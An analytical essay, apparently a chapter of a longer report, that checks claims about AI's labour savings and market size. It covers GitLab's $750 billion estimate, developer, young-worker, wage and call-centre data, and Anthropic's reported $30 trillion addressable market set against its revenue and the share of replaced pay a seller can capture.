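GitLab, which sells software development tools, asked senior executives how much AI saves them and estimated the savings at $28,249 per developer per year. It multiplied this by 27 million developers to get $750 billion worldwide, as HCAMag's *AI-powered software could generate US$750b in global value* reports. The exact product is $763 billion.

The multiplication assumes that an employer in India saves as many dollars per developer as one in America. Dividing the $28,249 by this report's estimates of what developers cost shows the problem:

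| | Average employer cost per developer | $28,249 as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $178,200 | 16% |
| European Union | $88,300 | 32% |
| China | $36,250 | 78% |
| India | $13,200 | 214% |

An Indian employer can't save twice what it pays a developer. Worldwide, employing 27 million developers at an average of $56,900 each would cost $1.5 trillion, so GitLab's total would mean that AI already saves employers about half of what they spend on software developers.

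A better method is to scale the saving as a percentage of pay. If developers at the surveyed companies cost the American average, the companies save 16% of pay. Applied to the $1.1 trillion the world spends on developers, that is about $180 billion. If those developers cost the European average, the worldwide saving is about $360 billion. Both figures still assume that every employer in the world uses AI as much as the surveyed companies do.

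The $28,249 figure is itself doubtful. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own work, and executives are further from the work than developers are. The executives also credited AI with a 44% increase in revenue over 12 months, which suggests they gave it too much credit.

Averaging the answers can also distort the results of such a survey. Suppose the head of a startup with 10 developers reports a saving of $60,000 per developer, and the head of a bank with 10,000 developers reports $5,000. The average answer is $32,500, but the average saving per developer is about $5,055.

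### Developer employment since 2022

The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 (about 19%) more than when ChatGPT came out, according to the Boston University economist James Bessen. Employment or pay might be expected to fall if AI were saving American employers 16% of their developer costs, but Bessen (2026) argues in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that AI makes software cheaper and better, so customers buy more of it.

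The 19% may be too high. The 2.5 million is much higher than the employer survey's 1.69 million for May 2025, so it probably comes from the household survey, whose figures for a single occupation vary a lot from month to month. That survey averaged 2.25 million software developers in 2025, which would still be an increase from the same starting point of about 2.1 million, but only of 7%.

Bessen also divides the inflation-adjusted output of American software by the number of developers. This measure of productivity grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. By 2025, output per developer was about 6% higher than it would have been had the earlier rate continued.

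That difference gives a rough ceiling on what AI had saved per unit of software by 2025. If AI caused all of it, the same software would have needed about 6% less labour, worth roughly $22 billion a year on an American developer bill of $383 billion. GitLab's figure would imply a saving of $61 billion. The $22 billion estimate depends on how statisticians adjust for software prices, which are hard to measure because products change so much. Bessen calls such a short series only suggestive, and the series ends before most of the agents in the Microsoft study were in wide use.

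### When cheaper software raises total spending

Bessen's argument depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a constant elasticity, the formula is:

> units bought after = units bought before × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

Suppose customers buy 1,000 units of software a year at $100,000 each, and all of the money pays developers. AI then halves the cost of a unit to $50,000, of which $40,000 pays developers and $10,000 pays for AI. Competition forces the price down to $50,000 as well.

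| Elasticity | Units bought | Total spending | Paid to developers | Paid for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | $71 million | $57 million | $14 million |
| 1 | 2,000 | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| 1.32 | 2,500 | $125 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| 2 | 4,000 | $200 million | $160 million | $40 million |

Total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1, but the developers' wage bill rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.32, because a fifth of that spending now goes to AI.

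AI reduces the labour cost of each unit by 60% in every row. Multiplying the original wage bill by 60% would give a saving of $60 million, but the wage bill falls by $43 million in the first row and rises by $60 million in the last. Estimates that apply AI's labour savings to today's wage bill have a serious weakness because they assume that customers will want the same amount of software when it costs half as much.

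Bessen's history supports a high price elasticity of demand for software. Output per developer rose by about 150% between 2003 and 2025, and employers still hired more developers. But demand for software also grew because of smartphones, cloud computing and rising incomes, so not all of the extra output was a response to lower prices.

The effect on jobs also depends on how quickly productivity rises. Bessen says software output has been growing by about 9.3% a year, and doubts that a "mere 50 percent improvement" in productivity would reduce the number of jobs. If that improvement took two years and output kept growing at 9.3% a year, output would be only 19% higher after those two years, and employers would need 20% fewer developers. Output would take about four and a half years to grow by 50%, unless lower prices made it grow faster.

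Demand can also level off. Bessen gives the example of the textile industry, where machines removed most of the labour from making cloth, yet employment grew for over a century because people bought so much more of it. By the middle of the 20th century, people had enough clothes that further price cuts no longer created jobs. Noahpinion suggests that today's software industry may already be mature in this way, and that the big gains could come from new kinds of software instead of better versions of Facebook and Amazon.

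### Young workers and hiring

Total employment can hide changes within it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5–5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. Employment at the companies in the data rose by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

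Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no such gap. About half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's office jobs.

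The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and base pay didn't adjust in the same way. The declines were largest where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after leaving out technology companies and computing jobs, so a slump in the technology industry isn't the only cause.

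The researchers are careful not to attribute the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs to AI. The two groups had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each job requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But it kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and borrowing costs alone can't easily explain that.

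The saving for employers is small so far, even if AI caused the whole gap. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 5% of exposed jobs and earn 60% of the average pay in them. They would then receive about 3% of the wage bill, and hiring enough of them to close the gap would add only 0.7% to it. The saving could grow, because an employer that hires fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced staff to pay later, though it may have to pay them more.

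### Wages

By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026) report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI. They found no detectable effect on employment. Their study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, published by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and used records of what people do with Claude to decide which were highly exposed. They estimate that 5.8 million workers together lose $28 billion a year.

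Edlich and Slok seem to mean that wages are 6.7% lower than they would otherwise be, since $28 billion is about $4,800 per worker, or 6.7% of a $72,000 wage. Their wording, a 6.7% decline in growth, makes the effect sound smaller. It could mean that wages rose by 1.87% instead of 2%, which would cost a typical worker less than $100 a year.

Their results don't suggest that employers are saving much on developers or other well-paid information workers. They found the largest effect for service workers, at 24.3%, and none for top earners. The slower wage growth among low-paid workers could also have other causes, because their wages had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic. Even if the $28 billion estimate is right, it is less than 0.2% of American labour income.

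Edlich and Slok found lower wages without job losses, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young workers without a matching change in base pay. Both findings could be correct, because the studies use different groups, pay data and measures of exposure. For the same reason, adding the two effects together would not give a reliable estimate of savings from AI.

### White-collar jobs

The broadest recent estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped found. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) find that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend.

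Of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, about 700,000 are a fall in employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that the trend predicted but employers never created. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The researchers say the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend in job growth. If growth in white-collar jobs had naturally slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year since 2019, for example because more people were retiring, the expected total would be about 0.7 million lower and the gap would be roughly half as big.

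The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The timing also suggests that AI isn't the only cause. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), finance, information and business services had been losing jobs since late 2022, before most companies could have reorganised work around AI. These industries kept increasing their output with fewer people, but companies that had overhired in 2021 could have done that without AI.

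Job advertisements provide better evidence of a link to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. This fits the payroll data on young workers, but industries that use AI widely also tend to have hired most heavily during the pandemic.

Even if AI had caused the entire gap, the saving would be only about $0.2 trillion a year, or about 2% of what American information workers earn. This assumes that each of the 1.5 million workers would have cost about $139,000 a year, the average for American professional staff. Many of the missing jobs were probably junior ones that pay less, so the saving would probably be smaller.

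### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for savings because so many of their staff leave each year. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts turnover at 30–45% a year in the United States. A company can therefore cut a tenth of its staff within months by not replacing people who leave, without paying for redundancies. The number of American customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000.

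The decline in call center employment is worldwide, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. It reported in October 2026 that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The last eight quarters were the only ones of the 70 tracked since 2009 in which employment fell from a year earlier.

Revelio Labs has some evidence that the weakness in call-centre jobs isn't just part of a general slowdown in office work. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT came out. Since then, call-centre jobs have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing. A weak economy would normally affect both. But the comparison can't separate the effect of AI chatbots from that of older changes that affect only call centres, such as customers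 solving problems themselves through apps and websites.

Some offshore centres are still expanding. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports strong growth overseas, and according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, Philippine employment in the sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Much of that growth came before companies had chatbots that could handle ordinary conversations, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect since 2023. But it does mean that American job losses can't all count as savings from AI, because a company that moves a job from Ohio to Manila pays less for labour even if software does none of the work.

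Most of the savings that call-centre companies announce are still only planned. TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts, so the total doesn't show how much AI would contribute. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25–50%. If clients expect those savings to be passed on as lower prices, TaskUs will keep little of the money.

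## From labour cost to market size: what AI sellers and investors claim

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, or 0.2% of the market of more than $30 trillion that the company reportedly planned to describe to investors. The $30 trillion is close to what the world's information workers earn, but it is far too high as an estimate of AI sales, because employers gain from AI only if its price plus the cost of checking its work is less than the pay it replaces.

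### From software budgets to payrolls

Business software companies have usually measured their market by customers' spending on software. For example, an accounting firm might employ 100 accountants at a full cost of $100,000 each per year and spend $2,000 a year per accountant on software. A company selling a better accounting program could earn up to $200,000 a year from the firm. A company selling an AI agent that prepares the accounts itself might count the firm's whole $10 million payroll as its market, which is 50 times as much.

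Worldwide, counting payrolls instead of software budgets makes the market about 20 times larger. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, according to the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). Information workers receive about $32 trillion, although that total includes China.

Adding the two markets together would overstate the total. If AI lets the accounting firm manage with 80 accountants, the firm also needs 20 fewer software licences and spends $40,000 less on software.

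### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion and Anthropic's $30 trillion

SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, told investors before it listed its shares in June 2026 that its total addressable market (TAM) was $28.5 trillion. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to give a figure above $30 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*). People familiar with the plans told the Journal that Anthropic had considered all the work AI models could complete. A TAM assumes that one seller wins every customer, so neither company was forecasting that much revenue.

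Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The revenue and spending figures in those filings are a better guide to the business than the market size in the August report, which came from unnamed people. The August report is not evidence of what Anthropic later told investors in writing.

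For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year. Both TAMs are about 12 times that. The $2.4 trillion probably excludes Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which index providers class as retail or communications companies, but adding them would close only a small part of the gap.

In *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion figure absurd because the US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. That comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic sells worldwide and the world economy is more than three times as large as the US economy.

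Both TAMs are just under half of the world's $62 trillion in labour income and fall within the plausible range of $25–35 trillion for information workers' pay. They are about twice SemiAnalysis's total and close to Mayfield's. SpaceX's figure may not be comparable, though, because the company also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

The two companies also seem to count much of the same market. Their figures add up to $58.5 trillion, or 94% of everything the world pays for work.

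Uber claimed a total addressable market of $6 trillion when it went public in 2019, by valuing every mile that people travel by private car and public transport. Its revenue for 2024 was about $44 billion, or 0.7% of that. Its customers paid about $163 billion in total, including the drivers' share, or 2.7%. Uber still became a large business. WeWork, the office rental company, cited $3 trillion for a 2019 offering that it then abandoned. Investors can therefore learn very little about a company's prospects from the size of the market it claims.

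Companies can also face legal action over their market estimates. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* cites a 2024 case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought against Zymergen, a biotechnology company, over its market estimate.

Two projections from IDC, a market research firm, measure AI's economic impact, which is much broader than AI companies' revenue. In research commissioned by Salesforce, which sells AI agents, IDC put the impact of AI agents and other "digital labor" at $13 trillion. It has also published a figure of $22.5 trillion for AI more broadly. Both figures are cumulative, unlike a yearly wage bill. If each covered five years, the yearly averages would be $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion.

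### The case for counting pay

Older business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them. AI companies argue that their models can now do whole pieces of work, such as drafting a legal document or writing and reviewing code. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan that the market for such a product is "essentially the labor market for that work output". If a client can buy a finished contract review from either a lawyer or an AI agent, the lawyer's fee is a more natural starting point for estimating the market than the price of the software a lawyer uses.

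Anthropic's revenue gives this argument some support. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers provided the other 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. The number of people who need a login limits subscription revenue but not usage revenue, because one employee can run many agents.

Existing customers have also increased their spending quickly. The prospectus gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This means that customers who were already buying a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much.

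But higher spending on AI doesn't show that customers are paying less for labour, because some of it pays for experiments or for work that nobody did before. Finishing work sooner doesn't necessarily save much labour either. The consultancy PwC reportedly used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days, but if applications spent most of those 10 weeks waiting for someone to read them, the saving in paid hours could be small.

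### The case against

Vested Finance describes the $30 trillion as closer to a payroll than a market. This is fair, because employers have no reason to pay AI sellers everything they save on wages.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, accepts that a company is worth more if its market is larger. But he complains that founders, venture capitalists and bankers have turned total addressable market (TAM) into a tool for gaming valuations. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), he made his own estimate of Anthropic's value after it filed its prospectus.

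The analyst, who distrusts TAMs, thought Anthropic's revenue could reasonably approach $1 trillion a year by 2036, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion, according to *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. His main forecast is about 3% of the reported TAM, but it still led to a valuation of $1.48 trillion for the company. This was close to the market's valuation three weeks later, when Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

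The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Brunicki expects professional investors to build their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts and planned products, and to treat the TAM as something like a mission statement. He thinks small investors are more likely to take it literally.

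Another objection is that many of the employers behind the $30 trillion are unlikely customers. According to an article in Fortune (2026), the leading AI companies have built their products for the top 15% of the global market, businesses with fast networks, skilled staff and plenty of money for computing. But workers in rich countries receive about three-quarters of the world's information pay, so sellers could still reach most of the payroll without selling to most of the world's employers.

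Sellers also benefit when people believe AI will replace a lot of work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. ION Analytics' *Anthropic's white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* calls the essay containing that warning a terrific sales pitch. He may still be right, so the forecast needs checking against evidence.

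### How much of the saving a seller can charge for

If AI replaces work that costs employers $1 trillion a year, and they pay 10–20% of that for the AI, the sellers' revenue is $100–200 billion a year. That percentage, called the capture share, affects their revenue as much as the amount of work replaced.

No one has measured the capture share across the economy, but earlier estimates of AI's cost and benefits imply 3–20%. O'Laughlin and colleagues think an agent returns 10–30 times its cost, which would make the share 3–10%. Appenzeller and Li estimate that heavy use of AI costs $10,000 a year per developer. At best, it saves half of a $100,000 cost, which would make the share 20%. Both estimates come from AI enthusiasts, and neither subtracts the time people spend checking AI's work.

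The checking limits what a seller can charge. In the earlier example of an American developer, AI avoided $376 of labour on one feature but took $193 of her time. The employer would lose money if the AI cost more than $183, or 49% of the labour avoided. The AI actually cost $10, a capture share of less than 3%.

Anthropic charges by the token and adds $0.08 per hour of activity for agents it runs on its own computers, according to Sacra. An hour of the American developer's time costs $94. AI companies don't normally set their prices as a percentage of pay. The capture share results from comparing a price based on computing with a cost based on wages, so it would vary by occupation and country even if every customer paid the same price.

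If AI sellers earned 10–20% of the pay they replaced, replacing the full $30 trillion would bring in $3–6 trillion a year. But based on the October 2026 task ratings, current agents could take over only about $17 trillion of information work, which would bring in $1.7–3.4 trillion. The work they could finish without a person pays at most about $3 trillion and would bring in $0.3–0.6 trillion. These amounts are for all AI sellers together and assume that every employer in the world buys.

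Mayfield's $6 trillion is a fifth of white-collar pay. By the same calculation, AI sellers that replaced all the work this fifth pays for would earn $0.6–1.2 trillion.

### How competition lowers the price

Suppose a job costs an employer $100 in labour. An AI can do it for $5 of computing, and checking and correcting the result costs the employer $50. If only one company has such an AI, it can charge almost $50. If a rival develops one that is just as good, the two can undercut each other until the price is not far above $5. The AI replaces as much labour as before, but the sellers' capture share falls from nearly 50% to a little over 5%.

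Prices have already fallen. Appenzeller and Li's typical query cost $2.25 with a leading 2025 model. At the prices Sacra lists for Anthropic's models in late 2026, the same query costs $1.50 with Fable 5.1, $0.60 with Opus 5.5 and $0.30 with Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. A customer's bill can still rise, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots did.

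Some customers can also do without the leading companies' models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Cursor, a coding company, built its Composer 2.5 model on one of Moonshot's. Brunicki expects cheaper models built for particular industries to put pressure on Anthropic's market share. Customers who stay with the leading companies can switch between them. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

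The best argument for a high capture share is that reliability is worth more to employers than a low price. In the developer example, cutting the share of features she has to redo from 20% to 5% saves $56 per feature, more than five times what the AI costs. An employer would therefore gain by paying several times as much for a model that fails less often. Anthropic charges two and a half times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5, so some customers evidently pay more for a better model. But a seller can charge extra for reliability only until its rivals catch up, and Sacra finds that companies often move work between Anthropic and OpenAI as new models come out.

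### Who keeps the saving

If the sellers receive only 10–20% of the pay AI replaces, the rest goes to other people. Who they are depends on how much competition there is, first among AI sellers and then among the employers who buy from them. The table shows an invented split of $1 trillion of replaced pay:

| Who receives the money | Few AI sellers | AI sellers compete | Employers compete too |
|---|---|---|---|
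| AI sellers | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Staff who set up and check the AI | $300 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Employers, as profit | $500 billion | $600 billion | $100 billion |
| Employers' customers, as lower prices | $0 | $0 | $450 billion |
| Remaining workers, as higher pay | $0 | $0 | $50 billion |

An accounting firm that adopts AI before its rivals can keep its fees the same and make more profit. Once the rivals have AI too, clients can ask for a lower fee and go elsewhere if they don't get it. Firms with few competitors can keep the savings from AI for longer.

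Workers who keep their jobs gain if AI makes their skills scarcer. An accountant who has to sign off the accounts might handle twice as many clients and ask for more pay. But her pay could also fall if colleagues who lost their jobs are willing to do hers for less.

The $32 trillion includes the pay of nurses and teachers, many of whom work for public bodies that make no profit. If AI saved teachers some time, taxpayers might pay less, or the school might keep its budget the same and offer smaller classes. In the second case, the school's payroll would not fall, but it would still have to pay for the AI.

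AI sellers don't keep all of their own share either. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of developing new models and running existing ones. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, according to Rijo. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees on sales through their online marketplaces, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year.

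### How falling wages shrink the market

An estimate of market size based on pay assumes that wages stay the same while AI takes over the work. But if AI can do a job cheaply, employers will offer people less to do it.

Suppose clients buy 200 million hours of translation a year at $50 an hour, or $10 billion in total. AI takes over half of those hours, and translators compete for the rest until the rate falls to $30. Translators now earn $3 billion, which is $7 billion less than before. Of that loss, $5 billion was pay for the hours that AI took over. The other $2 billion is a pay cut for translators who are still working, and the AI company earns nothing from it.

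The lower rate also makes it harder for the AI company to keep its price up. If it charges 15% of what a translator costs, its annual revenue drops from $750 million to $450 million when the translators' rate falls from $50 an hour to $30.

Edlich and Slok found lower wages in occupations highly exposed to AI, which would fit this pattern, although their results may have other causes. But wages need not fall if cheaper translation leads clients to order much more of it.

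The method cannot be used if AI does all of the work, because there would be no translators' wage to compare the AI's price with. That price would depend on the cost of computing and the number of sellers.

### Revenue compared with pay

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended filing that Rijo describes. Some sources, such as Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, give an earlier figure of $16.8 billion. Four quarters at the newer figure would total $67.8 billion, which is 0.23% of $30 trillion, or 0.45% of SemiAnalysis's $15 trillion. Sacra estimates that sales had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, which would raise the percentages to 0.27% and 0.53%.

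Anthropic is only one seller, so employers together spend more than this on AI. If Anthropic had a quarter of all sales, they would spend about $270 billion a year, still less than 1% of what information workers earn.

According to Fried, half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on its products in the third quarter. If payroll is a quarter of their expenses, that spending equals less than 0.4% of payroll.

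These percentages are small, but the market could become large. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but growing 47% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

The capture share makes it possible to estimate how much pay AI would have to replace for a seller to reach a given revenue:

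| Yearly revenue | Pay replaced if the seller captures 20% | Pay replaced if it captures 10% | Share of the $32 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026) | $0.3 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 1–2% |
| $200 billion (Damodaran's worst case for 2036) | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | 3–6% |
| $1 trillion (his main forecast) | $5 trillion | $10 trillion | 16–31% |
| $1.5 trillion (his best case) | $7.5 trillion | $15 trillion | 23–47% |
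| $30 trillion (reported TAM) | $150 trillion | $300 trillion | Over 400% |

To earn $30 trillion at these prices, a seller would have to replace more work than the world pays for. Damodaran's main forecast is possible but demanding, because a single company's AI would have to replace up to a third of today's information work. If total pay rises by 4% a year, it will reach about $49 trillion by 2036, and the share needed for $1 trillion of revenue will fall to 10–20%.

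The table counts all revenue as payment for work that people used to do, so it overstates the pay replaced. Some customers buy AI to do extra work or to replace other software. Anthropic also estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think many of these customers were querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models, a use that doesn't replace anyone's pay.

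Anthropic is reportedly aiming for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, and its computing contracts suggest that it needs roughly that much. It has committed to spend about $447.5 billion on computing before 2031, an average of $105 billion a year. If computing continues to take 58% of revenue, the company needs sales of about $181 billion a year. If all of those sales came from replacing labour, and Anthropic captured 10–20% of the pay it replaced, its AI would have to take over work that now pays $0.9–1.8 trillion a year.
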